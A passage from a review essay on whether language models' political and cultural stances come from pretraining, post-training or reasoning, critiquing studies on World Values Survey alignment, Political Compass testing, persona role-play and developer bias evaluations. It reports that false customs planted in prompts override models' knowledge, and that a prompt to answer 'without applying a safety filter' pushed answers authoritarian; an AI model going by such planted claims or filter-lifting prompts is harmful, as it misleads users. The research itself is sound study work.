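| No majority stance | 56 |

The model therefore took a side on 100 issues without any pressure from the format. Some of these are uncontroversial, since 25 of the 212 issues concern crimes or hateful ideologies, which almost everyone wants a model to oppose. Even if the 100 include all 25, the model also took a side on 75 others.

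On 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on a political website. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. On some issues, the models went further than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, but the models mostly wrote against it.

These results contradict the strong version of Tam's argument, that the lean appears only because the format demands a choice. They may overstate the lean in everyday use, though, because some of the issues, such as "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability", already sound favourable. Chalkidis also found that fixed templates can make a model look far more one-sided than realistic requests do. The task probably matters too, since an unfinished sentence about a policy is easy to complete with a description,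 while writing a poem or a speech usually means arguing for something.

An answer can list both sides and still present one more favourably. It can also avoid a slant by saying very little, which is why Phan and colleagues rewarded helpfulness as well as balance.

In *IssueBench*, neutrality depended on the topic. GPT-4o mini almost always wrote neutrally about the ethics of abortion, but it consistently supported gender-inclusive language and cuts in carbon emissions, which also divide Americans. The templates were the same and left the model equally free to hedge on every topic, so the lack of a forced choice can't by itself explain its neutrality on abortion.

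The more often GPT-4o mini wrote purely favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote purely critical ones when asked (a correlation of −0.65). Röttger and colleagues cannot say where these defaults come from. They suggest that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, without intending it to side with Democrats.

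## Whether knowing a culture's values explains the values a model gives

The World Values Survey asks people whether immigration strengthens cultural diversity in their country. In the Netherlands 71 per cent agree, compared with 19 per cent in Iraq, where 72 per cent disagree. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 chose "agree" when the prompt named no nationality.

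That answer doesn't show what GPT-3.5 had learned about Iraq. Here, a model counts as knowing a country's values if it can report them, for example that most Iraqis disagree. It can apply them if it can work out something new, such as how people in Basra would react to a poster welcoming migrants. Its default is the answer it gives when nobody has mentioned a country. A pollster who agrees with the Dutch can still predict Iraqi answers accurately, and a model could likewise predict Iraqi answers but give Dutch ones by default. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) also treats cultural knowledge and agreement with a population as separate questions in evaluating a model.

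Models learn most of their facts about countries in pretraining. If their default values followed from those facts, that would strongly support the view that pretraining fixes them. But if a model knows the values of many countries and gives only one set by default, its knowledge can't explain why it gives that set. The cause could be the amount of text from each country, training after pretraining, or the prompt.

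### What models store about different countries

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, measured cultural knowledge inside three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They used 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, based on a reference guide to national customs. In one, a guest gives the host of a birthday party a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host. The Indonesian custom is to put the present aside and open it later.

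The researchers gave each model a situation and the name of the country, then recorded its activations just before it began to answer. They averaged these activations over all of a country's situations and subtracted the average for all 75 countries. What remains is a list of numbers, v, that describes how the model's state for that country differs from its state for the others. The distance between countries j and k is

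distance = 1 − cos(v<sub>j</sub>, v<sub>k</sub>)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction. Arif and colleagues calculated a matching set of distances from the World Values Survey, using average answers to 33 questions about subjects such as religion, family and trust, plus two summary scores. The survey covers 43 of the 75 countries, which gives 903 pairs.

The two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.34 in Llama, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.52 in Qwen. Neighbouring countries tend to be similar in both, so the researchers also removed the effect of geography, which lowered the correlations to 0.25, 0.23 and 0.44. These figures come from layers chosen in advance. At the layer where the correlation was highest, it was above 0.5 in all three models before the adjustment for geography.

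The situations were mostly about manners and the survey is mostly about beliefs, so even a moderate match suggests that the models have learned something general about these cultures. But the measure only captures which countries resemble each other. A model could place Norway close to Sweden without having learned what people in either country think about immigration. The three models also arranged the countries similarly, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.86. Arif and colleagues think this similarity comes from how the training text describes countries. That is plausible, but they did not examine the text.

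Naming a country changes these activations, and in all three models naming the United States changed them least. This suggests that a model told nothing about the country is already in a state close to the one it would have for an American situation. The further a country's name moved the state, the more it tended to improve the advice (correlations of 0.49 to 0.65). The models had useful information about other countries but did not use it until the prompt named the country.

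### From knowing to applying

Persian etiquette includes *taarof*, a ritual in which a guest refuses food twice and accepts it on the third offer. A model may define *taarof* correctly and still fail to notice when someone breaks the rule. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 100 factual questions about Iran and 53 scenarios that require understanding its customs. The models averaged 76.7 per cent on the facts and 55.4 per cent on the scenarios.

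This gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The factual questions also cover history and geography, so the two sets do not test the same knowledge. In one published scenario, a mother forbids her feverish son to eat melon, and the model is asked why. To answer, it needs to know that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food, and a wrong answer may just mean that it never learned this. There are also only 53 scenarios, so each one changes the score by almost two points.

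The study's comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Dorna2 is more informative. Dorna2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B further pretrained on Persian news, social media, literature and web pages. Besides the facts and scenarios, both models judged 81 pairs of short stories in which one character follows a custom and another breaks it.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Dorna2 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 80% | 73% |
| Scenarios | 53% | 54% |
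| Accepts behaviour that follows the custom | 63% | 91% |
| Rejects behaviour that breaks the custom | 73% | 30% |

The extra Persian text mainly made the model more likely to say yes. It did not improve the model's factual knowledge or its ability to apply it, and accuracy averaged over both kinds of story fell from 68 to 60.5 per cent. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian texts usually mention traditions approvingly, so the model learned to approve whenever one came up. They also suspect that the new pretraining overrode scepticism Llama had acquired in post-training; although they call Llama the base model, their appendix describes it as instruction-tuned. On a survey of agree-or-disagree statements, a model with this tendency could appear to have adopted traditional Persian values when it had only become more likely to agree with statements about Persian subjects.

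Arif and colleagues also compared what models choose with what they write. When they named the country and offered two options, the models picked the customary behaviour in 75.6 to 87.3 per cent of cases. When the models wrote their own advice, it matched the custom in only 58.2 to 74.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that models recognise customs more often than they produce them. But a model can get half of the two-option questions right by guessing. If it knows a share k of the customs and guesses the rest, its score will be

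score = k + (1 − k) / 2

Solving for k gives about 51 per cent for Llama, 67 for Gemma and 75 for Qwen, close to the 58, 63 and 75 per cent they achieved in free text. Guessing could therefore explain most of the gap.

Changing the information in the prompt produced much larger differences. The table shows the share of free-text answers that matched the real custom.

| Information in the prompt | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
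|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| Country and its real custom | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Country and a false custom | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

In the last row, the prompt might claim that Indonesians open presents immediately. The models usually accepted such claims, even about customs they had described correctly when given only the country's name. The false claim had overridden this knowledge without erasing it. When the researchers blocked the connections through which Llama and Gemma draw on the claim while answering, the share of correct answers on customs the models had got right before rose from 25.5 to 88.9 per cent in Llama and from 17.6 to 85.7 per cent in Gemma.

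How the false claim was presented also affected the models' answers. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, no model answered correctly more than 7.5 per cent of the time, but when the user added a note of doubt, Qwen answered correctly 91 per cent of the time.

Teaching the models more about each country did not make them better at rejecting false claims about its customs. Fine-tuning on correct advice raised Llama's score from 58.6 to 70.4 per cent when the prompt named only the country, but lowered it from 17.3 to 5.7 per cent when the prompt also contained a false custom. Llama reached 85.4 per cent on the false customs only after the researchers added training examples that corrected such claims. Post-training can therefore change how much a model's answers depend on its knowledge, largely independently of how much knowledge it has.

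People don't apply their general values consistently either. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to fill in a standard values questionnaire and to rank the values that mattered to them in specific situations. The questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The prediction may be weak partly because a language model translated the situational values into the questionnaire's ten categories. But people's priorities also changed with the subject. Independence ranked well above conformity in personal life choices, but below it in questions of law and rights.

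A mismatch between a model's survey answers and its practical advice therefore doesn't by itself show that the model lacks cultural understanding. Yao and colleagues also had models answer as members of the four cultures. In nearly every case, the models' answers were closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what the participants themselves valued. This suggests that the models have learned a culture's public image better than its members' private opinions, as one might expect of models that learn from text.

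### The values models give by default

Psychologists use the acronym WEIRD for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which supply most of the participants in their research. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models' default answers are WEIRD. They gave World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen and the multilingual model BLOOM, and compared the distribution of each model's answers with that of people in each country. They then ranked the countries by similarity to the model and compared this ranking with rankings by each of the five WEIRD traits, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

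For GPT-3.5, tau was 0.42 for democracy, 0.28 for being Western and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other traits. GPT-4 and Llama 3 had similar results. BLOOM had lower values, 0.30 for democracy and 0.11 for being Western, which the researchers attribute to its training text, which covers 46 languages. They may be right, but the five models also differ in post-training, and a model that answers erratically would tend to show weaker correlations regardless of its training text.

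A model's default answers can resemble Western opinion because of training to avoid harm rather than because of Western text. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never justified", as did 91 per cent of New Zealanders and 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. A developer who trains a model to avoid harm would want this answer whatever the most common view in the pretraining text. Zhou and colleagues report that the less WEIRD models gave more answers that conflict with human rights. Three language models, including GPT-4 itself, classified 11.9 per cent of GPT-4's answers as violating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, compared with 15.6 per cent of BLOOM's. The pattern is uneven, however, as Llama 3 was about as WEIRD as GPT-4 but had more violations (14.7 per cent) than the less WEIRD Qwen (14.0 per cent).

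Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, make the bolder claim that models inherit a culture's values from their training text, as if through a gene. They gave 200 questions to GPT-4 and to a Chinese model, which they identify as Baidu's ERNIE Bot. In one question, an engineer must choose between a personal project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to put her project first, and ERNIE Bot advised her to help the team. On a scale from −2 (collectivist) to 2 (individualist), GPT-4 scored 1.21 and ERNIE Bot −0.89. GPT-4 also favoured equality between ranks, while ERNIE Bot was more accepting of hierarchy.

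The design can't support the claim about inheritance. Fenech-Borg and colleagues did not examine either model's training text, and they compared two finished commercial products whose post-training and company rules also differ. Each model answered each question only once, with some randomness in its choice of words. The paper does not explain how free-text answers were scored, and it omits the formula for its index of cultural alignment. It is also unclear which Chinese model they tested, because the methods section describes it as a leading Chinese model, "e.g.," ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. At most, the study suggests that an American and a Chinese product gave different advice. The experiment on Chinese state media by Waight and colleagues is much better evidence that training text can change a model's default answers, because they changed the training text of a single model.

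### Nationality, language and written reasoning

A reasoning model might bridge the gap between knowledge and default by recalling what people in a country believe before it answers. Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tested models on World Values Survey questions for 18 countries, telling them to answer as a real person from the country in question. They scored the answers as

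score = 100 × (1 − distance from the country's majority answers / largest possible distance)

The reasoning models in the table learned to reason by imitating examples from DeepSeek-R1. The last column gives the results when the prompt also included short statements of the country's norms, which a model derived from a small sample of the survey's results.

| Model | Type | Score | Score with norms in the prompt |
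|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Quick-answer | 62.96 | 64.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 64.13 | 65.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Quick-answer | 66.56 | 68.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Reasoning | 65.55 | 68.24 |

The reasoning version scored about one point higher in the Llama pair and one point lower in the Qwen pair, and these differences may come from the models' different training. Adding the norms raised all four models' scores by 1.1 to 2.7 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models make better use of norms than quick-answer models, but the advantage was less than half a point in each pair.

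An example from Wang and colleagues shows why reasoning may not help. The question was whether the respondent would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, and most Americans say they would. The reasoning version of Qwen, answering as an American, cited its "personal feelings and beliefs", then empathy and compassion, and answered that it would not mind. Its reasoning covered how a kind person would answer but left out how Americans usually do. After Wang and colleagues trained it on reasoning that refers to national norms, the model mentioned growing up in the United States and gave the majority answer. However, the average score rose only from 65.55 to 66.90.

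The example also complicates the idea that models default to American norms. When no country was named, the models that Arif and colleagues tested were closest to American manners, but here a model playing an American gave an answer that most Americans reject. Its compassionate answer sounds more like what an assistant trained to be kind would say than like a summary of public opinion.

The language of a question can change the values in the answer even when the question doesn't mention nationality. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 moral and cultural questions in several languages. In English, it tended to acknowledge a range of cultural practices. In Chinese, it put more weight on collective priorities and social norms and referred to Chinese customs, and in Hindi its answers reflected Indian traditions. Some answers also relied on Chinese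 government policy although the question hadn't mentioned China.

Longer reasoning probably isn't the main cause of these differences. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned longer in English and often wrote no reasoning when asked in Chinese, yet its Chinese answers still expressed distinct values. The language of the question seems to be enough to change the answer, as Waight and colleagues found for political questions. Marjanović and colleagues point out that the model was trained to reason only in English and Chinese, so its adaptation to Hindi probably comes more from pretraining than from its reasoning training. The references to Chinese policy could come from Chinese web text or from rules that DeepSeek applied later. Marjanović and colleagues describe their evidence on cultural values as initial, and part of it comes from questions they wrote themselves.

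### Whether training for truth produces a political lean

Political questions raise a similar problem, because a model's factual knowledge might push it towards one side. If a developer rewards a model only for true statements, such as that carbon emissions warm the climate, the model might also favour the claim that governments should tax emissions, a policy judgement that the fact does not settle.

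*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested reward models, which are used in preference optimisation, on left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. All the existing open-source models it tested scored the left-leaning statements higher. The researchers then trained new reward models to score true statements, such as everyday or scientific facts, higher than false ones, after removing the explicitly political content they found in the training data. The new models still gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

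This was an early sign that a political lean can appear without any political examples in the post-training data. It does not show that training for accuracy alone creates a lean, because the models had already been pretrained, and training for truth may have strengthened existing associations. For instance, a model could prefer left-leaning statements for their style if they more often sound like the scientific text it has learned to score highly. Some of the left-leaning statements may also have been better supported by evidence, in which case part of the preference would reflect accuracy rather than bias.

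The result is for reward models from 2024 and may not apply to current ones. An assistant may also lean less strongly than the reward model used to train it, since Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data usually changed stances less than fine-tuning did.

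## How quick-answer and reasoning models differ on contested questions

Researchers have compared reasoning models with quick-answer models in three ways, and each way tests something different.

### Three comparisons

The best-controlled comparison uses one model with its thinking switched on and then off. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic calls a hybrid reasoning model, lets users choose between a rapid answer and "extended thinking". The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in the answers must come from the thinking or from settings that changed along with it. Opus 4.5's "effort" setting, for instance, affects the length of the visible answer as well as the amount of thinking. The developer may also have trained the two modes on different examples, in which case some of the difference would come from that training rather than from the thinking itself.

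Other studies compare two models that a developer built from the same base, such as DeepSeek-V3, which answers at once, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first. The gap between such a pair has two parts:

R<sub>on</sub> − Q = (R<sub>on</sub> − R<sub>off</sub>) + (R<sub>off</sub> − Q)

Here R<sub>on</sub> is the reasoning model's score with thinking, R<sub>off</sub> is its score without thinking, and Q is the quick-answer model's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economic scores are R<sub>on</sub> = −3.0, R<sub>off</sub> = −2.6 and Q = −1.5. With thinking, the reasoning model is 1.5 points further left than the quick-answer model. Thinking accounts for 0.4 points of that gap, and differences in training account for the other 1.1.

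Researchers often can't measure R<sub>off</sub>. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases such as anchoring, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with thinking off and with thinking limits of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3 can't switch thinking off, so the researchers used quick-answer models from the same families as the zero-token baseline. For those two families, going from zero to 1,000 tokens also changes the model. Researchers can sometimes make a reasoning model skip its reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, as in the Olmo 3 study of output diversity, but the model may have had little training in answering that way.

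Researchers can also ask an ordinary instruct model to reason before it answers and compare the result with its immediate answer. This tests how writing out an argument affects the answers of a model without special training in reasoning. But the request also changes the prompt, which could affect the answer by itself, and a few sentences of justification are a poor substitute for the thousands of tokens a reasoning model may write.

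### Eight models and 300 ways of asking

Debevc and colleagues compared models' answers with and without thinking as part of a study of how much Political Compass Test results depend on how researchers give the test. They tested instruct versions of four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, from 4 to 32 billion.

For each model, the researchers drew 300 configurations from a space of up to 134,400. Each configuration combined one of 14 languages with an optional introductory text, a wording of the instruction, an order for the question and options, and a set of labels such as capital letters or numbers. Some configurations also gave the model a political persona. The sampling method used each value of a factor about equally often, so each language appeared about 21 times. In every configuration, the researchers gave the model all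 62 propositions and read the probability it assigned to each of the four options, which removes the randomness of a single written answer.

The test's owners do not publish its scoring formula, so the team rebuilt it. They submitted 372 randomly completed questionnaires to the website, recorded the scores, and worked out how much each answer counts. On 50 questionnaires set aside for checking, their version was typically off by about 0.003 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

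The reconstruction exposed several flaws. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score, and one, about restricting multinationals to protect the free market, affects neither. To compensate, the test gives economic answers more weight. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by an average of 1.11 points and the social score by 0.47. Random answers therefore produce two and a half times as much variance in the economic score as in the social score.

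The order of the answer options also affects a model's score. A model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", gets an economic score of zero and a social score of 4.36, well into the authoritarian half. To guard against this, the researchers reversed the options, the labels or both in equal shares of the configurations, so that the effect of preferring a position or label averages out to zero.

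### Where the variation comes from

Debevc and colleagues split the variation in a model's score into two parts:

Var(C) = E<sub>s</sub>[Var(C | s)] + Var<sub>s</sub>(E[C | s])

C is the score and s is a configuration. The first term measures how much the model's score varies when the prompt stays the same. The second measures how far its average score moves when the prompt changes. If a model always scores −2 under half the wordings and always scores 0 under the others, all of its variation comes from the second term. The first term accounts for all the variation in a model that averages −1 under every wording but divides its probability between several options.

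Researchers often set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero to get stable answers. In the four largest models, this left the total variation roughly the same. Answers varied less when the same prompt was repeated but became more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so they only looked more stable.

Language was one of the strongest influences on scores, often moving them by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the format of the options also affected them, while compressing the larger models to save memory made little difference. Even so, the larger models leaned economically left and socially libertarian on average. The team checked this by counting the answers that leaned that way, with 50 per cent expected by chance. On economic questions, the left-leaning share rose with model size from 50 to 71 per cent in Gemma and from 55 to 67 per cent in Qwen. The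 smallest Gemma model had no detectable lean, and even the largest took the right-wing side on more than a quarter of the economic propositions.

### Thinking on and off in Qwen 3

To compare answers with and without thinking, the researchers switched to English and had each Qwen model respond to a proposition in free text, with thinking on or off. The model then chose the option that matched what it had written. When the text stated a clear position, the chosen option agreed with it 95 per cent of the time across the Gemma and Qwen models.

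The team matched runs with the same model, persona and prompt. They tested four Qwen models under six conditions (no persona, four political personas and a centrist one), which produced 24 pairs of regions on the compass. Each region shows where the scores fell across different prompts.

| Measure | Result with thinking on |
|---|---|
| Area of the region | Smaller in all 24 pairs; median 51% of the area without thinking |
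| Spread of social scores | Smaller in all 24 pairs; median 56% |
| Spread of economic scores | Smaller in 16 of 24 pairs; median 85% |
| Average economic score | 0.33 points further left (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56) |
| Average social score | 0.20 points more libertarian, but the interval includes zero |

Thinking halved the area over which the answers were spread, mainly by making the social scores more consistent. It also moved the average economic position to the left. The social shift is unclear because the 8-billion-parameter model became more authoritarian while the other three became less so.

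A shift of 0.33 points is small, roughly what a model would get by moving one of its 18 economic answers a single step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". A prompt that told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" had a larger effect, moving social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction. The average economic shift also appears to cover all six conditions, five of which assigned a role, so it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking on the default position.

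Debevc and colleagues also cannot attribute the changes to thinking alone, because they followed the developer's recommended settings, which differ between the modes. Thinking mode ran at a temperature of 0.6 and normal mode at 0.7, which should make the thinking answers slightly less random. But another setting let thinking mode choose from a wider range of words, and its length limit was twice as high. The researchers describe the result as a difference between two complete ways of running the model. Repeating the test with identical settings would show how much of the difference comes from the reasoning.

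If reasoning does narrow the spread, one explanation is that the model's own text makes up so much of the context that the researchers' wording matters less. That would fit the answer-time position, since the model is responding to a context it has just written. But the content of that text still depends on training, and both rival positions also predict steadier results under varied prompts for a model with a learned default. The small economic shift fits them too, because both predict that added reasoning will rarely change a model's side.

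Research on social bias offers another explanation. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tracked models' predictions on pairs of cases as they reasoned. When a model ended with the same prediction for both cases, the difference in its confidence between them stayed near zero or shrank. When it ended with different predictions, the difference grew until the model was highly confident in the unequal treatment. The researchers conclude that thinking mainly strengthens confidence, which can help or harm fairness. If the same is true of political questions, thinking would make answers more consistent without making them more balanced.

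Debevc and colleagues also compared choosing an option immediately with writing first, which is similar to being asked to reason. Standard chat answers were 0.65 points further left on economics than immediate choices, and answers with thinking were 1.91 points further left than immediate choices. These figures suggest a much larger effect than the direct comparison in Qwen, but they depend on only 12 matching prompts for each model, while the 0.33-point estimate has much broader support. The standard chat figure also covers Gemma.

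### Model generation and thinking at OpenAI

The Political Compass shows which side a model's answers favor, whereas developers usually test whether the model treats users fairly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. On immigration, the strongly liberal prompt is a question about why the country funds "racist border militarization", and the strongly conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". The other three are a milder version from each side and a neutral question.

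OpenAI's test looks for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully when the user did not ask for that;
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more bias. The scale is strict enough that even OpenAI's model answers don't score zero.

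| Generation | Quick-answer model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Older | GPT-4o: 0.107 | o3: 0.138 |
| Newer | GPT-5 instant: about 30% below the older models | GPT-5 thinking: about 30% below the older models |

OpenAI describes the two older figures as worst-case scores. Although o3 reasons before answering, its bias score was 29 per cent higher than GPT-4o's. In the next generation, GPT-5, the quick and thinking versions improved by about the same amount. Bias therefore fell with the newer generation, but thinking had no consistent benefit. Thinking may still have had an effect, because o3 and GPT-4o differ in much more than whether they reason, and OpenAI gives a single rounded figure for both versions of GPT-5.

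All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. They showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, and strongly liberal prompts reduced their objectivity more than strongly conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias, partly because few users ask about politics.

OpenAI tested its own products and used one of the tested models to grade the results. It also had a political reason to report progress. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that a July 2025 presidential order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of government.

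### Later results and DeepSeek

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all gave more even-handed answers to its paired prompts with extended thinking on than with it off. Each model had the same weights in both modes, so this is stronger evidence about the effect of thinking than a comparison between different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o.

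But Anthropic ran the test with its public system prompt, which tells Claude to be even-handed. The extra thinking may just have helped the models follow that instruction, in which case it might not help without the prompt. A Claude model also graded the answers. On another measure, the models still differed substantially, with Sonnet 5 acknowledging opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

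*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) scored six models for partisanship and found the highest average in DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek Chat followed at 0.262, then a small Llama model trained on R1's outputs at 0.246, Claude Opus at 0.238, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at 0.225 and Claude Sonnet at 0.208. Reasoning models appear at the top, middle and lower end of this list, so the ranking gives no sign that reasoning itself makes a model more or less partisan. A model that can reason also may not do so on every topic.

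R1 scored high because it gave ready-made nationalistic replies to questions about China, without its usual reasoning. A comparison of average scores would have counted these replies as the behaviour of a reasoning model, although they look more like the result of a content policy. This difference between R1 and its quick-answer counterpart is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a model reasons through a political question.

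### Training models to reason like particular voters

Reasoning may matter more when a model has to give someone else's opinion. For example, a model could reason from a voter's earlier answers about taxes and welfare to their likely view of the minimum wage. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* by training a separate copy of a model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters.

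The training had two steps. First, the model learned from examples to write a short argument followed by an answer. Then reinforcement learning rewarded it when its answer matched the real person's or party's. The total reward was

R = 0.25 × format − 0.01 × |L − L*| + correct

The format term gives one point for each of four correctly placed tags, L is the length of the reasoning, L* is the desired length, and "correct" is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A well-formatted answer therefore earned as much as a correct one. The method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to a question and compares each reward with the group's average:

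advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

The team tested each copy on questions it had not trained on. The scores below are macro-F1, which counts each answer option equally, so a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer. Guessing would score 50 on the Swiss data, where the options were yes and no, and about 33 on the other datasets, which also had a neutral option. Each cell gives the score before and after reinforcement learning.

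| Model | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 → 66.9 | 49.0 → 52.5 | 42.8 → 40.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.1 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 49.4 | 35.1 → 38.4 |
| Magistral 24B | 67.6 → 70.7 | 51.9 → 53.2 | 39.2 → 45.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised eight of the nine scores, by between 1.4 and 6.5 points. However, the models had already learned to write reasoning in the first step, so the gains show the value of rewarding correct answers more than that of reasoning itself. Earlier training to reason gave no reliable advantage either. Llama 3.1, which had no such training, ended with higher scores on all three datasets than Qwen3, which did. Magistral, which also had it, did best but is three times as large as the other two.

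The copies matched left-wing people better than right-wing and centrist ones, most clearly in Switzerland. To find out why, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss candidate's answers, so that right-wing profiles became roughly left-wing, and trained Llama again. Scores rose for the right-wing candidates and fell for the left-wing ones, as expected if the model had a left-wing slant. But the reversed right-wing profiles still scored lower than the original left-wing ones, so some of the gap must come from the profiles themselves, perhaps because left-wing candidates answer more predictably. Another cause may be that right-wing voters in the American data chose "neutral" more often, an answer the models were especially bad at predicting.

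Left-wing and centrist candidates' copies ended up further right than the candidates, while right-wing candidates' copies ended up further left, so the copies did not drift left overall. This might reflect a centrist tendency in the base model, as the researchers suggest, but mistakes alone would have a similar effect. When a candidate holds nearly every right-wing position, almost any wrong answer moves the copy to the left. With only 12 test questions per Swiss candidate, a few mistakes are enough to move a copy noticeably.

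One example shows how a model's default view can persist even when its answer changes. Llama originally disagreed that it is no big problem if some people have better chances in life, because "everyone deserves an equal shot". The copy trained on a right-wing American agreed, arguing that some inequality encourages hard work, but added that everyone should have access to basic necessities and opportunities to improve themselves.

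### Judging political tweets in character

Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, changed only the prompt. They gave eight models 297 tweets about the 2020 American election and asked whether an imaginary person would find each one offensive. The person was a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist or a progressive, and was American, Polish or Russian, with each tweet presented in that person's language.

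The reasoning models distinguished between these people much better. DeepSeek-R1's judgements for the far-right person had correlations of between −0.37 and 0.01 with its judgements for the progressive. DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly everyone the same judgements, and its lowest correlation between any two people was 0.41. The researchers summarise the separation between political groups in one score:

separation = 1,000 × variance of the six average correlations between groups

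| Model | Writes reasoning first | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 100.03 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 89.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 32.23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 8.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 4.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 3.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 1.58 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 1.37 |

This score is an odd measure of separation because it depends on how much the six correlations differ from one another. A model would score zero if every correlation between its four groups were zero, but also if it gave all four groups identical judgements. R1 scores highly because it treats moderates and centrists as similar and the far right as very different. That pattern makes political sense, but the separate correlations are better evidence for it than the score.

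The filtering also favoured the reasoning models. Pihulski and Kocoń asked these models each question five times and discarded cases where the answers split three to two, which removed 9.3 per cent of cases for R1 and o4-mini and 22.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B. They kept every case for the quick-answer models. Removing doubtful cases makes the remaining judgements look more distinct, but is unlikely to explain the large difference between R1 and V3. Those two models also differ in training, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning at answer time.

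The researchers also did not check the judgements against those of real conservatives or progressives. A model that exaggerates how differently the two groups react would score well on separation but predict real people badly. Berdoz and colleagues tested accuracy better, and their improvements were much smaller.

The Qwen 3 comparison, which uses a single set of weights, offers some support. Scores varied less with thinking in all 24 pairs, 20 of which involved a persona. So the models played their assigned roles more consistently across prompts, although the differences in settings affect this result too.

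### Why playing a view differs from holding a default

Better reasoning could help a model work out what an assigned role implies without changing its default answers. Pihulski and Kocoń assigned a persona in every prompt, so their results don't show whether R1 has a stronger default than V3.

The views a model expresses in a role can be far from its default. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 with no persona, −7.42 when playing a Marxist and 6.94 when playing a supporter of free markets. The midpoint of the two roles is −0.24, so we can't infer the model's default position from the range of views it can play.

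A model's default views can still affect its answers when it plays a role. Playing a centrist made Gemma 3 27B's answers on economic propositions milder more than it made them balanced. The model chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on only 21 per cent of the propositions, compared with 61 per cent when it had no role, but 64 per cent of its answers still leaned left, slightly fewer than the usual 71 per cent.

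All the models struggled to play someone who is both left-wing and authoritarian. Excluding the smallest Gemma model, an average of 74 per cent of their economic answers went in the requested direction, but only 48 per cent of their social answers did. They fell short by giving left-wing reasons for libertarian positions, and almost never refused to answer. For example, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation and attention to the social causes of crime.

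## Whether written reasoning forms an opinion or justifies one already settled

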